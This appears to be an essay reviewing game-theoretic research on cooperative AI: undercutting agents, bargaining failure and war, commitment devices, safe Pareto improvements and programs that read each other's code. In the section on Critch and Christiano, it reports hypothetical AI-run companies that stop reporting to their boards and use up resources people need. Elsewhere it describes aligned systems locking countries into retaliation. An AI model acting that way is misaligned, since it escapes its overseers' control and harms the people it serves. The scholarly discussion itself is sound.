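If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. The other can then do better by dropping to 5, for 5 + 4 = 9. An agent's best response to any level above 0 is to go one lower, so this stops only when both choose 0. Each then gets 2, and an agent that switched to a higher level would get nothing, so both choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium.

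The agents can reach the lowest level by reasoning alone, without going down step by step. Whatever an agent expects the other to do, some level is better for it than 7, so a rational agent never picks 7. If both agents know this, the highest level either might pick is 6, and the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on. The agents each get 2 when they could have had 9 each, and the people who wanted a good service get the worst one possible.

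A bonus of 4 is large for agents that are meant to be almost aligned, since quality only goes up to 7, but a much smaller bonus has the same effect if the quality levels are closer together. Suppose both agents are at quality *q* and the bonus is *b*, so each gets *q* + *b*/2. An agent that undercuts by a step *d* gets *q* − *d* + *b*, which is *b*/2 − *d* more, so it benefits whenever *b* is greater than 2*d*. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a bonus of 0.03 is enough. Each agent's payoff is then always within 0.03 of what people want, yet the only equilibrium is still for both agents to choose 0, where each gets 0.015 instead of 7.015. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more levels can bring the agents as close to perfect alignment as anyone likes.

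Such a small bonus can do so much damage because an agent's choice depends on how its options compare. Near the top of the scale, an agent that moves one step down loses 0.01 in quality and gains 0.015 in bonus. The agent cares enormously about the difference between 7 and 0, but this doesn't affect its choice because no single step puts that difference at stake.

The result also depends on the kind of error the agents have. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent wants to undercut the other. Suppose instead that each agent dislikes effort, and loses 0.1 for every unit of quality it provides. An agent that drops from 7 to 6 saves 0.1 in effort but loses 1 in quality, so 7, 7 is an equilibrium. Every other tie is also an equilibrium, which leaves the agents with a selection problem, but nothing pushes them toward lower quality. The Traveler's Dilemma therefore proves that nearly perfect alignment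 can end in disaster, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. The likelihood depends on how often training produces agents that want to undercut each other.

Conitzer and Oesterheld offer another reading of the game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the two groups disagree slightly. This version is easier to believe because a rivalry between two companies could easily produce a small reward for undercutting, even if nobody made a mistake in training.

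### Would anyone really choose 0?

People often don't undercut each other all the way to the bottom. In an experiment published in 1999, Monica Capra and colleagues had students play a version of the Traveler's Dilemma for money. The students mostly stayed near the top of the scale when the bonus was small and moved towards the bottom when it was large. This is a problem for the argument, which is most striking when the bonus is tiny. With levels 0.01 apart and a bonus of 0.03, an agent gains only 0.005 by undercutting, and it takes 700 steps to get from the top to the bottom. A person could reasonably decide not to bother, or doubt that the other player would follow the logic all the way down.

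Software may be more likely than people to end up at 0, 0. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that adjust based only on their own payoffs would converge to that outcome. A program that adjusts its behaviour over millions of rounds can get there without reasoning through 700 steps, as long as it earns slightly more each time it goes slightly lower.

Simple programs can also produce absurd results without any strategic reasoning. In a talk in December 2023, Conitzer described two sellers on Amazon who let software set their prices for a book called *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at about 0.99 times the other seller's. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and planned to buy a copy from the first seller after making a sale. Each round of updates raised both prices by about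 25%. At that rate, a $35 book passes $20 million in fewer than sixty rounds. The price reached about $24 million before someone stopped it.

Each program followed its owner's rule exactly, but neither owner wanted to ask millions of dollars for a book about flies. Conitzer says the algorithms weren't sophisticated and probably did little harm. A slightly better program would have detected that something was wrong. The case is therefore weak evidence about advanced AI, and it suggests an objection to the whole argument.

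### The objection that capable agents would sort it out

In the Traveler's Dilemma, both agents prefer payoffs of 9 each to payoffs of 2 each. If they are much better than people at negotiating, they will quickly recognize this and look for a way to commit to the better outcome. People already escape many social dilemmas by signing contracts and setting up courts. Agents that could inspect each other's code, or work out the terms of a treaty in seconds, should escape more of them. On this view, we only need to make each agent aligned and capable, and the agents will cooperate because their principals want them to.

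Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave a strong version of this objection in an online discussion in 2021. She argued that if we can align one AI system with one user, we can ask that system to design a more cooperative one. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to change themselves, even if they thought there was only a small chance that others would do the same.

The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma show why this might work. Suppose an agent can turn itself into a *conditional* cooperator, which cooperates with other conditional cooperators and defects against everyone else. Against a defector it still gets 1, as before. Against another conditional cooperator it gets 3 instead of 1. If there is a 5% chance that the other agent has made the same change, the agent gains 0.1 on average. This makes the large assumption that each agent can reliably tell what kind of agent it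 is facing.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, predicts that AI will speed up history so much that changes which once took centuries will take a few years. He says there may well be terrible wars in that period, and that they will look like AI disasters to people watching from outside. But he thinks blaming them on AI is a bit like blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution. In his view, a later civilisation run largely by AI systems will have to deal with those wars, and our job is to make sure that some of those systems are looking out for human interests when they happen.

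Christiano makes an exception for risks that come early, before AI systems are competent enough to help much with them. He says we have to do a lot of the work on those risks ourselves. The early risk that frightens him most, more than war, is that people will come to want the wrong things when machines do most of their thinking, and that nobody will be able to notice.

### Critch and Christiano on companies without people

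Kosoy made her case in reply to Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda. In November 2020 Critch had published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored research areas by how much they would help humanity survive. He gave 1 out of 10 to research on making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, a score he called entirely subjective. He expected companies to release a system as soon as it was reliable enough, so he thought better research would mostly bring the release date forward. He didn't rate all work on many agents highly either, and gave reinforcement learning with several agents only 2.

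Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other things, such as speed, so they would use at least part of any improvement to make their systems more reliable.

Critch also answered readers who wanted to know what kind of disaster he had in mind. His March 2021 piece, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, contains several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is responsible. In the main one, companies buy software that can manage staff, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. Eventually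 the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up, no matter who is in front. In the same way, he thinks, aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop the production web, because competition would push another company to take its place. He recommends both making agents care more about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure.

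In the comments on the post, Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would do any of this, since the shareholders need oxygen too. He argued that if oxygen were running out, an aligned AI chief executive should put as much effort into securing it as into building factories, and should at least tell the board what was happening.

Critch answered that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in so often, because regular meetings made the company slower than its rivals. Every board would wish the others weren't doing this, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind. Christiano said this was a standard case of *mis*alignment. An AI system that keeps the board happy from day to day, while drifting further from what its members really want, is exactly what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

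They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to care about people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while a more humane owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He wrote that the humane owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case. Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would cost little in the long run, but he thought that ruthless companies could win quickly at the start. Christiano kept asking what advantage they would have, and Critch eventually said that he would try to clear up the confusion in another post.

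Christiano has the stronger argument, at least about the story as Critch wrote it. Critch's post describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks that training had tuned for productive business practices. Those companies were never reliably aligned with anyone, so their behaviour can't show what aligned companies would do. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and presented it as a failure of alignment. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, remarked that both stories need a failure of alignment *and* a failure of coordination, and would stop being plausible if we fixed either one. Critch agreed. If they are right, solving either problem would be enough, so the stories don't show which one to work on.

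Critch's post also includes a shorter story that depends less on misalignment. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically against any attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Critch argues that the countries' decision to deter threats with threats is just as much to blame as the faulty alarm that triggered the war.

One commenter suggested a version without the malfunction. The two systems are aligned but not very good at bargaining, and they commit their countries to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about the commitments and persuade them in good faith that this strategy is best. Carl Shulman, who had sided with Christiano, doubted that any government would irreversibly hand over such decisions to a system that was bad at making them. He argued that an AI capable enough to be trusted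 with nuclear weapons should be able to warn its leaders that war was likely. The commenter replied that leaders might see the system do well at everything else and assume it was good at these decisions too. They might discover their mistake only if researchers had already developed ways to test how AI systems handle conflict, which is the kind of research that funding for cooperative AI would support.

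### Why capable agents might still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) address the objection more systematically. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They argue that separate research on conflict is worth doing only if AGIs would sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict, and only if alignment isn't the whole remedy. Alignment might not be enough, because aligned systems could still start wars that none of their principals would endorse on reflection. It might also be unnecessary for some purposes, since we would be better off with a system that isn't spiteful even if alignment fails.

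The second post in their series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, accepts much of the optimists' case. AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of them, or two AGIs might jointly build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. But these measures could take time, and a side that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall dangerously behind. AI systems might also be able to start a devastating war several years before they can examine each other's inner workings, in which case they may be no better than people at avoiding it. This answers the hope that later, wiser systems will deal with conflict, because those systems can't prevent a war that happens before they exist.

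Some of the obstacles could remain however capable the systems become. Even agents that can make perfectly credible commitments may have to choose them before they know what others have committed to. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken would normally toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, which gives each of them 1 on average. Each driver can now lock the steering wheel in advance, without seeing whether the other has done so. A driver who locks the wheel alone gets 1.5, because the other has to swerve and take 0.5. If both lock their wheels, they crash and get 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other driver locks the wheel. Locking yields 1.5(1 − *p*) on average, and not locking yields (1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*, so locking is better whenever *p* is below one half. If both drivers think the other will probably not lock, both lock their wheels and crash. Each reasoned correctly from what they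 believed, but without the locks they would have tossed the coin and avoided the crash.

Kosoy could reply that more capable agents would use conditional commitments, such as "I will go straight unless you have locked your wheel too". Clifton and colleagues agree that these would help, and suggest that agents could arrange them in layers, so that if two commitments clash, a further round of bargaining resolves the conflict. But someone has to think of this before an agent makes the first unconditional commitment, because that commitment can't be undone.

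Clifton and colleagues also warn that becoming *somewhat* better at commitment could be worse than not improving at all. If nobody believes an extortionist's threats, the extortionist has no reason to make any. If nine victims in ten believe them, making threats is profitable, but the extortionist has to carry them out against the tenth to stay credible. If everyone believes them, everyone pays and no threat is carried out, though the victims are hardly better off. So the damage from executed threats can rise before it falls as credibility improves, and a researcher who makes AI agents' promises more credible can't assume this makes the world safer.

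Finally, training could make agents want to fight. Suppose developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 improves its relative position by 2, so this kind of training rewards spite. Clifton and colleagues think an agent is unlikely to care only about harming another. But even mild spite makes war seem less bad to an agent and shrinks the range of peaceful deals it would prefer to fighting.

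These arguments make it plausible that alignment isn't enough, but how much they matter depends heavily on timing. If AI systems become good at bargaining before anyone trusts them with weapons or large parts of the economy, Christiano's division of labour seems sensible. If they get that power first, people can't leave the research on cooperation to them. Clifton and colleagues expect most disagreement to be about how likely such scenarios are, since few people would deny that aligned systems *could* end up in a war.

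They don't think researchers have to solve bargaining completely before then. They suggest, among other things, a manual for the people who oversee early AGIs, explaining which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to forbid. The overseers' main task would be to keep an AI system from making a threat or demand that it can't take back before anyone has thought it through.

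## Bargaining failure and ways to limit its cost

A war, a strike or a lawsuit ends with each side holding some share of what they fought over. If they had agreed on the same shares at the start, they would have avoided the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes the central puzzle about war as why it happens despite these losses. Saying that both governments expected to gain from fighting doesn't explain why they passed up a deal that would have given both of them more.

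Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost each side *c*. A expects *p* − *c* from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − *p* − *c*, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*. Both sides prefer any share for A between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* to war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In his example, two people have to divide $100, but they can instead pay $20 each to fight over it, with an even chance of winning it all. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

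The argument assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Fearon also sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm. Something like the second case could easily arise with AI agents, since a company might reward an agent for winning disputes without penalizing it for the legal costs. But an agent that ran up those costs would be failing its principal, which is an alignment problem.

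### Deals that nobody can rely on

Fearon finds three explanations of war between rational states that this argument doesn't rule out: the prize can't be divided, the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal, or one side knows something the other doesn't and has a motive to lie about it.

He thinks indivisible prizes are the least convincing of the three explanations. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Only one prince could hold it at a time, but they could in principle have taken turns, and states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on something else. Mafia families apparently avoided wars over construction contracts by drawing lots. Clifton also rejects indivisibility as an explanation. In the simulated war described earlier, the loser still has to hand over the territory, so the difficulty is one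 of commitment.

Commitment can fail even when each side understands the other perfectly. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both sides that much. They would both rather split the prize evenly than fight, but neither can trust the other not to strike. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a side destroyed by the first strike can't retaliate in the next round. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they more often shrink the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

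He considers *preventive* war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, more common. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year, and A would win a war with probability 0.4 this year but 0.8 in any later year. B values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, and a war costs B 1. If B fights now, it has a 60% chance of holding the territory forever, worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 5 after subtracting the cost of war. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of the territory from next year on. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B gets only 1 now and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.9 in total, so B attacks now.

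A would gladly prevent this by promising to take only 0.4 of the territory forever. B would then get 0.6 a year, worth 6, and A would avoid its losses from the war. But next year A would have a strong incentive to break the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. He adds that the rising state may even gain by giving away some of the resources that are making it stronger.

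Clifton applied this analysis to AI systems in his agenda and concluded that the two explanations to worry about were commitment and private information. He also warned that greater openness between AI systems could help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device while it's still being built, but openness can also encourage commitments, since a driver in a game of Chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it happen.

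### The low offer

Private information can cause a war even if both sides would keep any deal they made. Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. A wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A knows whether it is strong, but B knows only that the chance of this is 30%. B makes one offer, and they fight if A refuses it.

A strong A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and a weak A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. B therefore has two sensible offers (assuming that A accepts when it is indifferent):

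| B's offer to A | If A is strong (30%) | If A is weak (70%) | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | They fight, B expects 0.1 | A accepts, B keeps 0.7 | 0.52 |

B makes the low offer, and they fight 30% of the time. Each war wastes 0.2, so the average loss is 0.06. The low offer is better for B whenever A is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, so B isn't making a mistake. As Fearon puts it, a state that isn't too afraid of war will run some risk of it to get better terms.

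B can't find out how strong A is by asking. A weak A would also claim to be strong, because B would then offer 0.7 instead of 0.3, so B ignores the answer. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more convincing by mobilising troops, which a weaker or less determined state would be afraid to do. But as Fearon points out, mobilising can itself bring on a war.

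Some evidence suggests that training can make AI systems harder bargainers. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on negotiations in which neither side knew what the other wanted. An agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated human negotiators did. The system was small by today's standards, but we would expect this result if an agent learned that hard bargaining gets better results on average.

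### Proof of strength

Now suppose that A can prove its strength, perhaps by letting B's inspectors count its missiles or letting B run a copy of its software. A strong A shows its evidence, and B offers 0.7. If A shows nothing, B infers that it is weak and offers 0.3. B therefore learns A's strength either way, which economists call *unraveling*. They never fight, and B's average payoff rises from 0.52 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

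B gets the whole saving of 0.06. A strong A gets 0.7 whether it fights or lets the inspectors in, so it will refuse an inspection that harms it even slightly. B could promise 0.75 to an A that proves its strength and still keep 0.25, more than the 0.1 it expects from war. But once the inspectors have reported, B knows that A would settle for 0.7, so A has to trust B to keep its promise.

Inspections can also expose things A needs to hide. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, the Russians were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because the Russians wouldn't have believed a mere announcement, and if Japan had explained its war plan, winning could have become harder.

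DiGiovanni and Clifton add a problem of this kind to a model like the one above. A has a weak point in one of two places, and anyone who inspects A's forces will learn which. Suppose that if B launches a surprise attack on the right place, B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.2, while if B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.1. B won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection it would attack, and a strong A would end up with 0.5 instead of 0.7. So A keeps the inspectors out, B makes its low offer, and they again fight 30% of the time.

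The proposed solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a *commitment device*, a rule that sets what that side will reveal and how it will act, depending on the other side's device. A's device might let the inspectors in only if B's device commits B to leaving the weak point alone and giving A 0.75 if A turns out to be strong and 0.35 if A turns out to be weak. The two sides then avoid a fight, and A gets 0.05 more than before in either case. B gets 0.25 or 0.65, which averages 0.53, slightly more than the 0.52 it expects from the low offer.

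DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. The parties can reach a feasible outcome in equilibrium if and only if it gives each party, whatever that party privately knows, at least the payoff the others could hold it down to without revealing their own private information to it. In the proof, each device checks that all the others are the expected ones. If they are, the parties reveal all their private information and carry out the planned actions. If one party submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it, so it can't gain by deviating.

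The theorem assumes that:

- the parties agree on how likely each possible secret was at the outset
- they can prove the truth about themselves and can't fake the proof
- they can all see the same trustworthy random signal, such as a public coin toss
- the devices really do bind them

The deal above is possible only because the parties can prove the truth. In earlier work on commitment devices by the economist Françoise Forges, the parties couldn't prove anything, so they were limited to outcomes in which nobody would want to lie. That rules out this deal, because a weak A would want to pretend to be strong and collect 0.75.

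DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. Their basic devices are brittle, because each recognises only one particular device and would punish a different one that behaved identically. Their more tolerant version uses computer programs and builds on research into programs that read one another's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical, and that the two sides' commitments may be incompatible.

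I think the most serious limit is equilibrium selection, a problem this theorem shares with the folk theorem for repeated games. If A's device requires 0.75 for a strong A and B's device will concede only 0.71, each device treats the other as a deviator and punishes it. A and B could therefore still go to war over how to divide the savings, even though they have solved the problem of private information.

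### Two fair answers

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues including Clifton and Dafoe, studies this kind of failure. In its main example, two agents each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

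Both agents know all the payoffs and neither wants to cheat, but there is a case for more than one outcome. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives equal payoffs and is better for whoever does worst. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their average payoffs, a standard Nash proposed. Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when developers train their agents on different principles like these. The disagreement arises here because the payoffs are asymmetric. If they were 3, 2 and 2, 3 instead, every impartial principle would recommend a fair coin toss.

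Impartial principles do rule out some demands. If the options were payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second agent would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial principle supports it, because the total is lower, the split is less equal, and the worse-off agent gets less.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents with two methods known to produce cooperation. One was LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The other was a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a chosen principle of fairness and punishes defection. The agents played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky, and two games about collecting coins on a grid. The researchers then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately.

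In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary coin game, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, these agents did slightly worse than pairs that had trained together when both followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated another agent's version of fair play as cheating and punished it.

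This is useful evidence because the Prisoner's Dilemma was a standard test of cooperation in machine learning. It has only one obvious way to cooperate, so agents can pass without settling a disagreement about fairness. But the agents were simple and the researchers chose their principles for them, so we can't infer from the results how often separate companies would train agents on incompatible principles.

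Stastny and colleagues also tried giving each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable principles. When an agent saw that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its own set. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if their sets had no principle in common.

However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either Bach or Stravinsky will end up with whichever its stubborn partner insists on. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on each option half the time. The developers' choice between stubborn and flexible agents then looks like this:

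| | Second is flexible | Second is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **First is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First is stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, with stubbornness in place of going straight. Making agents more open-minded helps, but developers then face the same contest earlier, when they decide how open-minded their agents should be.

### Making disagreement cheaper

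Parties that can't agree on an outcome may still be able to agree on how to make their conflict less harmful. Clifton's agenda mentions *surrogate goals*, an early proposal of this kind by Tobias Baumann. An AI system would come to care about something harmless as much as it cares about the things its principal values. An extortionist could then threaten the harmless thing instead, and little would be lost if the threat were carried out.

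In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the *safe Pareto improvement*. In their setup, principals have delegates play a game for them without knowing how the delegates will play it. The principals look for new instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

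Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a compact definition. Start with any game and remove every strictly dominated action, repeating until there are none left. The result is the *reduced* game. Two games are *isomorphic* if we can pair up each player's actions so that the player's payoffs in one game are those in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it doesn't change which gambles a player prefers. A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the old one if:

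1. their reduced games are isomorphic, and
2. every outcome of the new reduced game is at least as good for every player as the matching outcome of the old one, and at least one is better for someone.

The approach relies on two assumptions about the delegates. They never choose strictly dominated actions, and they play isomorphic games in the same way.

Here is one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, retold with delegates. Two delegates play Chicken, but the second has an extra option, to concede, which gives its principal 0 and the other principal 8. Swerving is always better for the second principal than conceding, so its delegate would never concede. The principals now tell their delegates to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving. They reveal the papers together and then follow a rule that the principals have agreed on:

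| What the delegates choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

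Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the new game is isomorphic to the original. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each delegate dares one time in six. No outcome is worse for either principal, and most are better.

The principals might not have been able to agree on an outcome directly. If each is confident that the other's delegate would back down, each expects 5. No agreement can give them both 5, because their payoffs add up to at most 8. But both can accept the new instructions, since each still gets 5 if its prediction is right, and gets −2 instead of −9 if both delegates dare.

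The rule still includes a chance of a real crash because the worst outcome has to stay bad in proportion to the others. If crashing became harmless, delegates would have more reason to dare, and we could no longer assume that they would play as they had before.

That requirement also means that many games have no safe Pareto improvement of this kind. In the ordinary Chicken described earlier, the three outcomes without a crash are all on the Pareto frontier, so their payoffs can't change. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the crash can't improve either.

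### Payments, bets and renegotiation

Several later papers look for ways around this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players pay each other, as in the example above, or destroy some of their own payoff. Paying each other can help even in a game of Chicken without an option to concede, as long as the payoffs are slightly asymmetric. In one version, the first player gets 6 for daring alone while the second gets only 5, and the other payoffs are as in the table. This version has a safe Pareto improvement that benefits only the first player, whose payoff rises from 1 to 2 when it swerves alone, from 3 to 3.6 when both swerve, and from −9 to −6 when both dare.

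They also show that a computer can find such improvements efficiently. Whether the players can pay each other or destroy payoff, the problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the game. The same method can look for the improvement with the largest total gain, or the one that gives the most to the player who gains least.

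To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Written games with payments produced improvements more often than the earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. Allowing players to destroy payoff also helped. Because real disputes aren't random games, these results compare the methods but don't show how common safe Pareto improvements are in practice.

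For ordinary Chicken, they propose bringing in an outsider. The players again write down their choices. If both write "straight", they both swerve instead and pay their combined payoff of 2 to whoever holds a certain ticket, so each still ends up with 0. The players sell the ticket to the outsider beforehand and share the proceeds. If they toss coins, as in the equilibrium described earlier, both write "straight" one time in four, so the ticket is worth 0.5. Each player's average rises from 0.75 to 1, the same as if both always swerved.

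This works like insurance in reverse, with the players taking a fixed sum at the start and paying out when things go badly. Only the outsider needs an opinion about how the players will behave. The scheme also requires that the outsider can't influence the game and that the players don't learn anything from the price. Someone who has bet on a crash has a reason to cause one, so I expect the first condition to be hard to guarantee in practice.

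*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a different approach, called *renegotiation*. Each side's program first works out what it would do by default. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, such as a crash, the programs switch together to an outcome that is better for both sides. Otherwise, they keep their defaults.

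All of these methods need commitments that the other side believes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, looks for improvements that need only promises that others can later verify were kept. Oesterheld and Conitzer have also applied the idea to people who choose the rules for others. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they imagine someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. But sometimes one game is better than another however the players would play them, and the person choosing can then decide without working out which equilibrium the players would reach.

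### Fighting over the improvement

One objection is that the parties will fight over which improvement to adopt. In the game where the second delegate can concede, the original payoffs add up to at most 6, while the principals can share up to 8. Raising all of the first principal's payoffs by 2 and leaving the second's unchanged would be a safe Pareto improvement, and so would the reverse. Each principal could declare that it will accept only its own favourite, and if both do, their delegates play the original game and may crash.

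This problem is smaller than the one the principals started with. If the talks fail, the principals face the game they would have faced anyway, so they lose little by trying unless the talks change how the delegates play. A principal who feels cheated might tell their delegate to be tougher, and then the improvement would no longer be safe to propose.

To test how serious the problem was in their random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the players' favourite improvements differed and how much each player would gain under the other's favourite. Disagreements were easiest to resolve under Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which principals have their delegates play with altered payoffs. Payments make safe Pareto improvements more common, but they tended to make agreement harder, because any money one player receives comes from the other.

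## Commitment and programs that read each other's code

Most ways of limiting the losses from bargaining require at least one side to be able to bind itself. Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. The first is by whether a party can make the commitment alone (*unilateral*) or several parties must consent, as in a contract (*multilateral*). The second is by whether the commitment fixes what a party will do whatever happens (*unconditional*) or makes it depend on something else, such as what the other side does (*conditional*).

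A unilateral, unconditional commitment can win a game of Chicken, as when one driver locks the steering wheel and the other sees it in time, but it doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row commits to cooperating, Column defects and Row gets 0. If Row commits to defecting, both get 1, as they would have anyway. In 2009 the economist Ludovic Renou studied a milder version, in which players give up some of their options before the game starts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* explains that this can help when giving up a threat encourages the other side to cooperate, but that it can't produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

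Suppose Row instead commits to cooperating if and only if Column does. Column now gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates, and a single conditional commitment has solved the dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues think these commitments are harder to make, probably because a party has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. They give the example of an agreement among American states to award all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state commits separately, on condition that enough others do the same.

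If both players commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the outcome is unclear, because they keep their commitments whether both cooperate or both defect. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai and three colleagues described a set of commitment devices that avoids this circularity. They proved a folk theorem for two-player games, showing that these devices let players reach in a single round the same wide range of outcomes that very patient players can sustain by repeating the game. Each player can still choose to play the game in the ordinary way, without a device.

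### A program that recognises its copy

A computer program is a convenient way to write down a conditional commitment. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, the other faces defection and gets at most 1. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, which gives the same range of payoffs as the folk theorem for commitment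 devices.

Reading code adds equilibria without removing the old ones. Two programs that always defect, whatever they read, are still in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium in which the original players don't randomise remains in the same way. So code-reading makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to select it.

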